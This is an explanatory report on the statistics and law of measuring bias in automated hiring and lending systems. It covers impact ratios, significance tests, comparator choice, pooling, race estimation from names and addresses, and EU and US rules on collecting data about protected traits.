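In 2015 a group of computer scientists published a formula they named "disparate impact". A data set had disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes was no more than 0.8 of the majority's. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how the agencies' rule became this formula. The formula turned what agencies would generally treat as evidence into a definition. It also extended the rule from hiring and promotion to any decision with a good and a bad outcome, reduced several racial groups to two, and used the majority group for comparison instead of the group with the highest rate.

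The last of these changes can alter the result. Suppose most applicants are white, and an employer selects 50% of white applicants, 70% of Asian applicants and 42% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.84 if the software divides by the majority's rate, but 0.60 if it divides by the highest rate, as the guidelines require.

Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven fairness tools they examined in February 2022 suggested an 80% threshold. Aequitas, an open-source auditing toolkit, treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, even for false positive rates, which the guidelines never mention. The documentation for audit-AI, a tool from the hiring-software company pymetrics, described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Fairlearn did not suggest a threshold, but one data scientist who looked for one there took the 80% figure from IBM's toolkit instead.

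Watkins and colleagues are right about the name and the threshold, but they go too far in calling the metric irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact. A court needs the selection rates to judge whether a practice disadvantages one group more than another, and dividing one rate by the other is a reasonable way to compare them. However, the software's green tick at 0.8 has no legal authority, and Watkins and colleagues report that American courts give more weight to significance tests.

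### Could chance explain the gap?

The usual test for two selection rates is the z-test. It divides the gap by its standard error, which is roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce if both groups had the same underlying rate:

z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[ p × (1 − p) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ]

Here *s₁* and *s₂* are the two groups' selection rates, *n₁* and *n₂* are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups combined. If chance were the only cause of the difference, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time. By convention, analysts call a result outside that range statistically significant.

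The table shows the test applied to three invented cases and the worked example. The last column gives the less successful group's rejection rate divided by the other group's.

| Selected in each group | Impact ratio | z | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 and 7 of 20 | 0.70 | 1.0 | 1.30 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 and 4,500 of 10,000 | 0.90 | 7.1 | 1.10 |
| 980 of 1,000 and 940 of 1,000 | 0.96 | 4.6 | 3.00 |
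| Worked example: 300 of 600 and 150 of 400 | 0.75 | 3.9 | 1.25 |

#### Twenty applicants in each group

If an employer selects 10 of 20 people from one group and 7 of 20 from another, it fails the four-fifths rule, but chance could easily explain the gap. Under a z-test, the probability of a gap at least this large is about 34% if both groups have the same chance of selection.

The z-test is an approximation that is unreliable with so few people, whereas Fisher's exact test calculates the probability exactly. Keeping the number selected fixed at 17 of the 40 applicants, it considers every way those 17 places could have been divided between the two groups and adds up the probabilities of all the splits at least as lopsided as the real one. The total is 52%. Watkins and colleagues note that courts regard both Fisher's test and the chi-squared test (which is equivalent to the z-test when there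 are two groups) as reliable, and have to choose between them on the facts when their results differ. Here the evidence is weak on either test.

Weak evidence of a gap does not show that two groups are treated equally, because a test can miss a real difference when the sample is small. If the system's true rates were 50% and 35%, a z-test with 20 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in six. A report on a small employer should therefore describe a failure to find a significant difference as inconclusive rather than as a pass.

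#### Ten thousand applicants in each group

Selection rates of 50% and 45% satisfy the four-fifths rule, but chance would almost never produce such a gap with 10,000 applicants in each group. The gap also matters in practice, since a 50% rate in the second group would have meant 500 more selections. According to the EEOC, a small difference can amount to adverse impact when an employer makes many selections, so analysts should calculate its significance.

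Statistical significance would be no better as a pass mark. With 100,000 applicants in each group, rates of 50% and 49.5% give a *z* of 2.2. Nearly every gap in a large vendor's data will be significant, including many too small to matter.

#### A step that nearly everyone passes

A system that passes 98% of one group and 94% of another rejects the second group three times as often (6% against 2%). The ratio of the pass rates is still 0.96, far above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. The rule would raise a concern only if the second group's rejection rate exceeded 21.6%, nearly eleven times the first group's. Colorado's draft test for life insurers would not flag the difference either, because the pass rates are less than five percentage points apart.

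The agencies anticipated this problem in their commentary, using the hypothetical example of an employer that rejects anyone with an arrest record. Nationally, this excludes 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of non-Hispanic white people, so the ratio of the selection rates is about 0.94. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the national sample is large and Hispanic people are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified.

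Fraud and identity checks usually let most people through. For any step like this, a fairness tool should show the ratio of rejection rates beside the impact ratio.

#### What counts as a large enough gap in court?

The best-known American benchmark is "two or three standard deviations", which the Supreme Court took from a jury selection case and applied in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977). The number of standard deviations plays the same role as *z*. Chance produces a gap of more than two standard deviations about 5% of the time and more than three about 0.3% of the time, so three is a much stricter standard than two. The Court added that it was not requiring precise calculations.

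The European wording is looser still. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British rule that let employees claim unfair dismissal only after two years in the job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court asked whether a "considerably smaller" percentage of women than men could meet it, and thought these figures did not appear to show such a difference. But it said a smaller gap could be enough if it was persistent and relatively constant over a long period. National courts also had to consider whether the figures covered enough people and whether they reflected chance or a short-term effect.

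When the British courts applied this, a majority of the House of Lords decided that the gap had lasted long enough to count, but the government won because it could justify the rule. A tool for European use therefore needs to plot the gap over time. A single *z* value cannot show whether a gap has lasted, and in a national data set like this one even a trivial gap would be statistically significant.

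### Who should be compared with whom?

In *Hazelwood*, the federal government accused a suburban St. Louis school district of discriminating against Black teachers. The trial judge compared the small share of teachers who were Black with the small share of pupils who were Black and saw no problem. The Supreme Court called this a fundamental misconception and said the right comparison was with qualified teachers in the district's labour market. The statistics therefore depended on which area counted as that market.

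The Court then had to consider where that market ended. In St. Louis County, 5.7% of teachers were Black. Adding the city of St. Louis, which was trying to maintain a teaching staff that was half Black, raised the figure to 15.4%. Hazelwood had hired 405 teachers in two years, of whom 15 were Black. The expected number was about 23 at the county rate and about 62 at the combined rate. The shortfall is 1.7 standard deviations for the county alone and 6.5 with the city included, so the evidence is weak under the first boundary and very strong under the second. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to choose between them.

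Hazelwood argued that the race of its applicants would be better evidence than the racial makeup of the labour market. The Court agreed that applicant data would be "very relevant" if it could be produced. In a separate opinion covering both *Hazelwood* and *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, Justice White (1977) joined the Court's opinion in *Hazelwood* but had reservations about how little attention the applicant pool had received.

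Online application software has made applicant data much easier to obtain, but people can still dispute which group the system's recommendations should be compared with. In the worked example, group B makes up 40% of applicants, 33% of qualified applicants and 33% of the people the system recommends. Suppose group B also makes up half of the local workforce. The system looks neutral when its recommendations are compared with qualified applicants, less favorable to group B when they are compared with all applicants, and least favorable when they are compared with the workforce.

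Each comparison suits a different complaint:

- All applicants are the natural starting point when the claimant challenges the system that sorted them.
- Qualified applicants are a fairer comparison if nobody disputes the qualifications, such as a medical licence for a doctor. If the claimant is challenging the qualification itself, this comparison assumes the employer is right. An analyst who compared only high school graduates in *Griggs* would have found no effect from the diploma requirement.
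- The workforce or the general population is more useful when the employer's own conduct shaped who applied, for example through targeted advertising. It also suits jobs that most people could do. In an earlier case about truck drivers, the Supreme Court accepted a comparison with the general population, because many people can drive a truck or learn to.

A court can dismiss a discrimination claim early if its statistics describe the wrong group of people. Two Black men sued the technology company NTT Data after it withdrew job offers because of their felony convictions. They relied on national figures for racial differences in convictions. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim because nothing showed that the national pattern held among people qualified for those jobs.

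### Which differences may an analyst control for?

Choosing a comparator often means deciding which differences between people to set aside. Conditional demographic disparity, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell have proposed as a standard starting point for European cases, makes this decision explicit. The analyst subtracts a protected group's share of accepted people from its share of rejected people. The analyst does this separately for each set of applicants who are alike in some relevant respect, such as the job they applied for, and then averages the results, weighting each by the number of applicants in the set.

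In the worked example, group B makes up 45% of the rejected applicants (250 of 550) and 33% of those recommended (150 of 450), a disparity of 12 percentage points. Suppose the 1,000 applications were for two different jobs.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Office job | 240 of 400 recommended (60%) | 60 of 100 recommended (60%) |
| Warehouse job | 60 of 200 recommended (30%) | 90 of 300 recommended (30%) |
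| Both jobs | 300 of 600 recommended (50%) | 150 of 400 recommended (37.5%) |

Within each job, the system recommends the same share of applicants from each group, so the conditional disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most of group B applied for the job that was harder to get.

If applicants chose freely between the jobs, the employer would probably be right to say that this clears the system. But if the employer's website showed the office vacancy mainly to people in group A, or a recruiter steered group B towards the warehouse, controlling for job would hide the discrimination. Duke Power could have produced a similar table by comparing Black and white workers only within each department.

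A factor can be relevant to the job and still be a bad control, because it may result from the treatment that the claimant is challenging. Previous salary and managers' ratings are common examples. Leaving out a legitimate factor is also a mistake, because the analyst then blames the system for differences it did not create. No statistical test can distinguish these situations. The analyst has to know how the factor arose, and a court may have to decide whether the employer can rely on it.

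In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), a case about the pay of Black staff at a North Carolina agricultural service, the US Supreme Court held that a regression could support a discrimination claim without including every measurable factor. Omitting a factor normally affects how persuasive the analysis is, not whether the court may consider it. An employer that objects should have to show that including the missing factor would change the result.

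Each extra control also divides the applicants into smaller sets. An analyst who controls for job, location, education and experience may end up comparing three people with two, which is too few for any gap to be statistically significant. A tool should display the number of people left in each comparison and warn the user when a gap loses significance only because the sets have shrunk.

### Subgroups, stages and repeated tests

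Separate figures for each trait can hide a disadvantage that affects only people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups apply, and an employer selects 60 white women, 60 Black men, 40 white men and 40 Black women. The employer has selected half of the applicants of each sex and half of the applicants of each race. A report with one table for sex and another for race would show equal selection rates, although Black women's selection rate is two-thirds of white women's or Black men's.

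In their 1979 commentary, the agencies did not require employers to compare subgroups defined by both race and sex. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have an impact on a combination of the two. That may have been reasonable for a written test, but a machine-learning model can respond to combinations of inputs, so software should compare these subgroups.

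Whether a disparity affecting people with a combination of traits supports a claim depends on the court. In 1976 a federal trial judge in Missouri refused to let Black women who had lost their jobs at General Motors combine race and sex in one claim. A federal appeals court disagreed in 1980 and treated Black women as a distinct protected group. In *Parris* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rule cannot discriminate on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation under the employment directive if it does not discriminate on either ground alone. Software should therefore show European users the results for each trait as well as the combined results.

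#### A fair total does not excuse an unfair stage

A difference at one stage of a process can also be offset at a later stage. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state required candidates for promotion to supervisor to pass a written exam. Of 48 Black candidates, 26 passed (54%), compared with 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The impact ratio was 0.68 and *z* was about 3.8. The state then promoted 11 of the 48 Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the 259 white candidates (14%).

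Connecticut argued that this "bottom line" was a complete defence. The guidelines gave the argument some support, because the agencies had said they would not usually examine the individual parts of a process if its overall result showed no adverse impact. The Supreme Court rejected the defence by five votes to four, reasoning that Title VII protects individuals and that the Black candidates who failed the exam gained nothing from the promotion of others. The agencies' policy governed only how they used their own resources.

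An employer that uses an automated filter before human interviews is in a similar position. If the filter disproportionately rejects one group without justification, favouring that group's remaining candidates at interview does not make the filter lawful. A tool should therefore report the selection ratio at each stage, because a good final ratio can hide a poor earlier one.

#### More tests produce more false alarms

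An analyst who checks each job, stage and subgroup may run hundreds of tests. At the 5% level, 20 independent tests of an even-handed system have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" gap. The four-fifths rule adds comparisons that are easy to overlook, because the analyst picks the group with the highest rate after seeing the data, and that group's rate may be highest partly by luck.

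The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps that an analyst flags. It uses each gap's p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. Suppose an analyst tests five jobs at an employer and gets p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The analyst compares these values, ranked from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The third value is the last one within its limit, so the analyst flags the first three jobs. Without a correction, the analyst would flag four. The stricter Bonferroni method, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would flag only one.

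A correction for multiple tests suits a regulator or vendor that is searching many jobs for problems. It suits a single applicant much less well, because she is challenging the hiring for one job and did not choose how many others the employer would test. If the correction were applied to her claim, the employer could weaken her evidence by adding tests to its report. The tool should show the result with and without the correction.

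### How a vendor's average hid disparities in particular jobs

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of a hiring vendor's real decisions, shows that results depend heavily on whether an analyst pools the data. It uses records from pymetrics, the company behind audit-AI. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

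Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random profiles in its database. The model scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as a recommendation. Applicants who scored lower were unlikely to advance, since the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

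Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was 0.90. Earlier research by pymetrics staff also found no pooled ratio below 0.8.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and *z* was at least 1.96, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race.

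| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, no correction | Adverse impact, Benjamini–Hochberg correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| Asian | 883 | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| White | 877 | 1.9% | 0.5% |

The 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, not of all 1,746, so it amounts to about 82 positions. But those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black people, and 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' summary for general readers, gives 26% as the share of applicants, but in the paper it is the share of applications.) If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications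 from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

#### How disparities cancel out

Two jobs with 100 applicants from each group are enough to show how pooling can produce this result.

| | Group A | Group B | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 70% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Job 2 | 40% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 55% | 55% | 1.00 |

The gap in each job fails the four-fifths rule and is statistically significant (*z* is 2.9 in Job 1 and 2.8 in Job 2), but the pooled rates are identical. Conditional demographic disparity also hides the gaps, because it averages the two jobs' disparities, about 21 points and minus 20 points, to nearly zero. A tool that reports this measure must also show the figure for each job.

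In the office and warehouse example, pooling had the opposite effect and created a gap that neither job had. Pooled figures can therefore be too lenient or too harsh. The unit of analysis should match the decision being challenged. The guidelines start with the selection process for each job, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that a vendor's data needs the same treatment. They also point out that New York City's official example of a bias audit appears to merge records from several employers.

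Pooling is still useful because a position with 25 applicants will rarely produce a clear result by itself. The guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. A claimant suing a vendor over a model that several employers use would also want the combined figures.

#### How far can the findings be taken?

Only 40% of applicants reported their race, and Bommasani and colleagues did not try to guess the race of the others. They expect their figures to understate the total harm, because they could not count affected people who did not report their race and could not test many positions. This argument is persuasive for the number of people affected but less so for the percentages, which could be too high or too low because applicants who report their race may differ from those who do not.

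The data is also international. London was the most common city, and only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, although more than half gave no country. The results therefore apply an American test to many jobs that American law may not cover. Even for the jobs it does cover, the results do not establish a violation, because the researchers had no independent measure of whether the games predict performance, could not tell whether a less discriminatory model was available, and did not see whom the employers finally hired.

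The disparities arose even though the games did not ask for names or race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that she guessed some game behaviour acts as a proxy for race, but she noted that the study has no causal evidence for this. Another possibility is that a model can meet a ratio of 0.8 on the vendor's test group but miss it on later applicants, so an employer should repeat the test on its own applicants after launch.

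The study also found that the same people tended to be rejected everywhere. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, significantly more than if the decisions had been independent. In an earlier experiment that sent about 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies, the rate of complete rejection was about what independent decisions would produce. Discrimination law gives little help to someone who is rejected everywhere for reasons unrelated to a protected trait. But if the people rejected everywhere come disproportionately from one group, tests of individual positions will understate the effect of the vendor's software on that group's chances of finding work.

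### What the user should have to choose

A fairness tool should have no single pass mark, because each candidate for one fails on ordinary data. It should instead refuse to produce a finding until the user has chosen the decision unit, the comparator and the test, and has given a reason for each. For the worked example, the record might look like this:

| Choice | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision unit | The system's recommendations for one job, January to June | The claimant is challenging the automated filter, not the interviews |
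| Comparator | Everyone who completed an application | The claimant disputes the employer's definition of "qualified" |
| Controls | None in the main result; years of experience in a second result | The parties disagree about whether the job requires experience |
| Test | Two-sided z-test at the 5% level; Fisher's exact test for any group with fewer than 30 people | The main groups are large, but some subgroups are not |
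| Correction for multiple tests | None for the main result; Benjamini–Hochberg for subgroups | The claim concerns one comparison, but the subgroup search involves several |

The report would then give the selection rates, the impact ratio of 0.75, the *z* of 3.9 and the 50 extra recommendations that group B would have received at group A's rate. It should use the four-fifths rule only as a label, and only for American employment decisions.

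Where possible, the user should make these choices before seeing the results, since anyone who can try several comparators will be tempted to keep the most convenient one. If the user later changes an entry, the tool should keep both versions, because an opponent may have a good argument for the other comparator, and a compliance officer will want to know before the hearing whether using it changes the result.

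## How can bias be measured without data on protected traits?

Calculating the impact ratios and error rates described so far requires data on each person's group, which many organisations do not have. If the employer in the worked example had not recorded who belonged to group B, it would know that the system recommended 450 of 1,000 applicants, but not how many of the 450 came from each group. A system that uses postcodes or college names can still disadvantage a group when nobody has recorded the trait.

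### Why the data is missing

In Europe, the main obstacle is Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It prohibits collecting, storing or otherwise processing special category data unless an exception applies. Such data includes ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are protected by discrimination law but are not special categories (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025, *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*). A European employer can therefore usually test for sex bias with its ordinary records, but not for ethnic bias.

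Some of the exceptions are hard to use for routine testing. An organisation can process the data with people's explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and a job applicant may fear that refusing will count against her. The organisation can also process the data to bring or defend a legal claim, but this helps little before there is a dispute.

In the United States, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask credit applicants about their race, religion, national origin or sex, to keep loan officers from using this information in their decisions. Mortgages are the main exception, because lenders must ask for this information so that regulators can monitor them. Lenders may also ask as part of a "self-test" of their compliance, but they must tell applicants that they do not have to answer.

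Employers may ask applicants about their protected traits, but many do not reply. In the study of pymetrics' hiring models, only 40% of applicants gave their race. Missing answers distort the measurement most when people's willingness to reply depends on the result. Suppose the employer in the worked example surveys applicants after its decisions. In group A, 40% reply whether or not the system recommended them. In group B, 50% of the recommended applicants reply, but only 30% of the others. Recommended applicants then make up 120 of the 240 replies from group A and 75 of the 150 from group B. Both selection rates appear to be 50%, so the measured impact ratio is 1 instead of the true 0.75. Asking before the decision avoids this problem, although people who expect discrimination may still decline to answer.

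#### The proposal to end employers' reports

Since 1966, large American employers have had to send the EEOC an annual count of their workers by sex, race and job category on a form called the EEO-1. The form typically covers more than 50 million workers at 73,000 employers (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). In July 2026 the EEOC proposed abolishing the form, along with similar reports from unions, apprenticeship programmes, state and local governments, schools and universities (EEOC, 2026). Employers would also no longer have to keep the records needed to complete the reports.

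The EEOC argues that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate to correct imbalances, and that forcing employers to classify workers by race may violate the Constitution. It also objects that the categories allow a comparison of Asian and white workers but not of Korean and Indian workers. The agency could still demand records from an employer while investigating a complaint.

A group of former Democratic commissioners and legal counsel replied that there is little evidence that employers routinely use the data for quotas, according to Olson and Savage. They say the data prompts employers to look for unnecessary barriers. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat still on the commission, cited an investigation into a California supermarket chain, where the form showed that nearly all employees were Hispanic.

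The EEOC is right that an imbalance proves little by itself. The EEO-1 counts employees, not applicants, so it can't be used to calculate a selection rate. But a regulator can still use it to decide where to investigate. The agency also argues that most of the data is irrelevant because many employers face no relevant complaint in a given year. This argument is weak when applied to automated hiring, because rejected applicants rarely know how the system treated others and so have little reason to complain.

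The proposal was open for comment until 24 August 2026. If the EEOC adopts it and also withdraws the Uniform Guidelines, which tell employers to keep selection records by race and sex, federal rules will give employers much less reason to hold this data. Some state and local rules will still require some of it. CHRO Association's *EEOC Moves to Scrap EEO-1 Reporting* lists similar requirements in California, Illinois, Massachusetts and New York City, and Littler's *EEOC Proposes Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements* adds that Colorado will require reports in the EEO-1 format from July 2027. Disability data is shrinking too, because federal contractors had to stop using the government's disability self-identification form by 21 September 2026, according to DLA Piper's *US federal*.

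### What does Article 4a of the EU AI Act allow?

While the EEOC moved to collect less data, the EU made it easier to use sensitive data for bias testing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 4a to the AI Act. The GDPR lets legislation authorise the use of special category data for reasons of substantial public interest, and the 2026 regulation's preamble states that detecting and correcting bias is such a reason.

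Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use the data for the bias checks that Article 10 requires of them. It also lets deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of any other AI system or model, use the data to look for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to cause unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not require this second group to test for bias.

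In every case the processing must be strictly necessary. "Useful" is not enough, so an employer that could answer its question with anonymous totals may not collect each applicant's ethnicity. All six of these conditions also apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data by technical means and protects it with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
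- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access strictly.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have worked.

The GDPR still applies alongside these conditions. Article 4a covers only the detection and correction of bias, so a bank could not rely on it to use ethnicity in deciding whom to lend to. Using ethnicity that way would probably also be direct discrimination.

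#### What changed from Article 10(5)

The former Article 10(5) of the AI Act had the same safeguards but applied only to providers of high-risk systems. A company that bought a hiring system could not rely on the article to test that system on its own applicants. This was a serious gap because the provider's results may not hold for the buyer's applicants. The European Union gives another example, systems that score applications for public permits and licences. These may not count as high-risk but can still exclude a group from a public service.

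The change in timing also helps because Article 4a already applies, so providers can test their systems before most of their high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

#### Is the wider exception safe?

The privacy objection is that organisations can lose or misuse the data they hold, as the Dutch tax administration misused data on the citizenship of childcare benefit applicants. Extending the exception to every AI system also lets many more organisations hold such data, including some with poor security. The EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that the processing remain strictly necessary, with a clearly defined scope and robust safeguards, according to National Law Review. The final text keeps the strict necessity test, but its scope is still wide.

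Supporters reply that undetected bias also violates people's rights. The European Disability Forum (EDF, 2026) warns that biased AI can harm disabled people. The Dutch student grant case, described below, shows how long harm from bias can continue when nobody has the figures to detect it.

The supporters have the better argument, as long as someone enforces the conditions. But each organisation decides for itself whether its processing is strictly necessary, and Article 4a does not require advance approval, so a data protection authority may see the reasons only after something has gone wrong.

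Two of the conditions also make auditing harder. The ban on access by other parties may prevent a deployer from sending ethnicity data to an outside auditor, although it is unclear whether the ban covers a contractor who works only on the deployer's instructions. A cautious deployer would run the auditor's code on its own machines and release only the totals. The duty to delete the data is a problem because a claimant may challenge the system years later. Before deletion, the software should save the code, the model version and the counts behind each result. It should merge or suppress very small counts, since they could identify people.

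Article 4a may also be unavailable for simple scoring rules, because the AI Act is not meant to cover systems that only apply rules written entirely by people. Yet such rules can discriminate as badly as a learned model.

### Estimating race from a name and an address

When American lenders and regulators have no race data, they often estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates race from surnames and addresses. A team led by Marc Elliott at the research institute RAND published it in 2009 for use in health research. The CFPB later used it to examine car lenders, and Colorado's draft test for life insurers also estimates race from names and addresses.

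BISG starts with census figures on the racial make-up of people with each surname. It then updates them using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, which here is the person's neighbourhood:

P(group | surname, neighbourhood) = P(group | surname) × P(neighbourhood | group) ÷ the sum of the same product for every group

Suppose 40% of the people with an applicant's surname are Black, 50% are white and 10% belong to other groups. Suppose also that 0.3% of the country's Black population lives in her neighbourhood, along with 0.1% of its white population and 0.2% of everyone else. (Real neighbourhoods contain much smaller shares.)

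| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability from surname | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Share of the group living in the neighbourhood | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Product | 0.0012 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 |
| Product ÷ total of 0.0019 | 63% | 26% | 11% |

Her surname alone made her more likely to be white, but the neighbourhood reversed this.

The second row gives the share of each group that lives in the neighbourhood, which is easy to confuse with each group's share of the neighbourhood's population. If the country is 13% Black, 60% white and 27% other, the neighbourhood's population is about 25% Black, 39% white and 35% other. An analyst who multiplied the surname probabilities by the neighbourhood percentages would count the size of each group twice and conclude that the applicant was 59% likely to be white.

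BISG also assumes that surname and place of residence are unrelated within each racial or ethnic group. This assumption fails if, for example, Black immigrants with distinctive surnames live in different areas from other Black residents. The method works less well for Black and white Americans who share common surnames and live in mixed neighbourhoods.

#### Why the estimates distort disparities

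An analyst can use the probabilities in several ways. One is to pick a threshold, such as 80%, and treat everyone above it as a member of the group. The applicant above would drop out of the analysis, because none of her probabilities reaches 80%. Another is to weight people by their probabilities, so that she counts as 0.63 of a Black applicant and 0.26 of a white one. A third is to fit a straight line to approval rates at different probabilities of being Black, and take the difference between the line's values at 0% and 100%.

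These methods can give very different results even when the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from a neighbourhood where 80% of applicants are white and the rest are Black, and 1,000 from one where the proportions are reversed. BISG gives everyone the correct probability for their neighbourhood. The table shows the gap in approval rates, in percentage points, for two such lenders.

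| | Lender approves 60% of white and 40% of Black applicants in both places | Lender approves 60% of everyone in the mostly white place and 40% in the other |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 20 | 12 |
| 80% threshold | 12 | 20 |
| Weighting | 7 | 12 |
| Straight line | 20 | 33 |

The first lender treats Black and white neighbours differently. Weighting hides most of this difference because it gives neighbours the same probability of being Black, which spreads their results across both groups. The true impact ratio is 0.67, but the weighted estimate is 0.87, which passes the four-fifths rule. The second lender treats neighbours alike but favours one neighbourhood. In this case, the threshold exaggerates the gap because it counts everyone in the mostly Black neighbourhood as Black and everyone in the other as white.

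*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) tested the first two methods, thresholding and weighting, on public mortgage data that includes applicants' actual race, using location as the proxy. Thresholding generally overstated the disparity, by an amount that depended heavily on the cutoff chosen, while weighting tended to understate it. A lender and a regulator could therefore start with the same estimates of applicants' race and each choose the method that suited them.

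A better approach is to report a range. In the table, the true gap always lies between the weighted and straight-line figures. This holds when Black applicants do no better than white applicants with the same estimated probability of being Black, and when applicants with a higher estimated probability do no better than others of their own race. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used a similar range in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* to study the US tax authority, which does not record race. They found that the agency audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers. Even the lower figure is a large disparity, so the finding is clear despite the uncertainty. The researchers also checked their assumptions against North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race.

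A range of this kind suits a regulator studying a large population. It is much less useful to an individual claimant, because BISG cannot establish what race she is or how the employer perceived her. Estimating ethnicity from a surname may also need an exception under the GDPR, because the Court of Justice held in 2022 that data which indirectly reveals a sensitive trait can count as special category data. Most EU countries also don't publish the table of surnames by ethnic group that BISG needs.

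### Collecting the data without letting the decision maker see it

Asking people about their protected traits is usually better than estimating them, and people may be more willing to answer if the decision maker cannot see their responses. An employer can ask a trusted third party, such as a university or a statistics office, to survey applicants, each of whom gets a code. The employer sends the third party the codes and decisions, and the third party matches them to the survey responses and returns only totals for each group. The third party still holds sensitive data, so it needs its own legal basis and good security.

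Encrypted computation reduces the need to trust anyone with applicants' answers about protected traits. In one version, an applicant's device records 1 if the applicant belongs to group B and 0 if not, then splits that number into two random-looking shares. The employer receives one share and the regulator receives the other. Suppose the system recommends three applicants, two of them from group B, and all sums keep only their last three digits.

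| | Employer's share | Regulator's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant 1 (group B) | 640 | 361 | 1 |
| Applicant 2 (group A) | 215 | 785 | 0 |
| Applicant 3 (group B) | 902 | 99 | 1 |
| Total | 757 | 245 | 2 |

Neither side can learn anyone's group from its own column, but adding the two totals shows that the system recommended two people from group B. Employers in Boston have used this kind of technique to pool pay data by sex and race without revealing their payrolls.

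Some people may not answer even when encryption protects their answers, so low response rates can distort the result, as in an ordinary survey. An employer could also learn an applicant's answer by requesting a total for that applicant alone. The software therefore has to refuse to give totals for very small groups and reject pairs of requests whose groups differ by only one person.

### How official statistics exposed a Dutch risk profile

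A public body can sometimes test its system for bias without collecting data on ethnicity, because a statistics office already holds it. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, did this after journalists questioned how it checked grants.

Students who lived away from their parents could get a larger grant, and DUO wanted to find those who had given a false address. From 2012 to 2023, it gave students a score between 0 and 180 based on their type of education, age and distance from their parents' home. Vocational students, younger students and those living near their parents got higher scores. Staff used the scores to help choose whom to investigate, sometimes with a home visit. According to DataGuidance, the Dutch data protection authority found that DUO had based these factors on "experience and common sense" without objective justification.

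The first findings of bias at DUO relied on surnames. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that a journalistic investigation, and then the consultancy PwC, found that DUO's investigators often targeted students with a migration background, but neither had hard figures on who those students were. DUO then asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for totals.

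The office counted students by origin for each combination of education, age and distance. It worked in a secure environment, rounded the counts to the nearest ten and did not publish results for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, used these counts to test the risk profile without learning any individual student's background.

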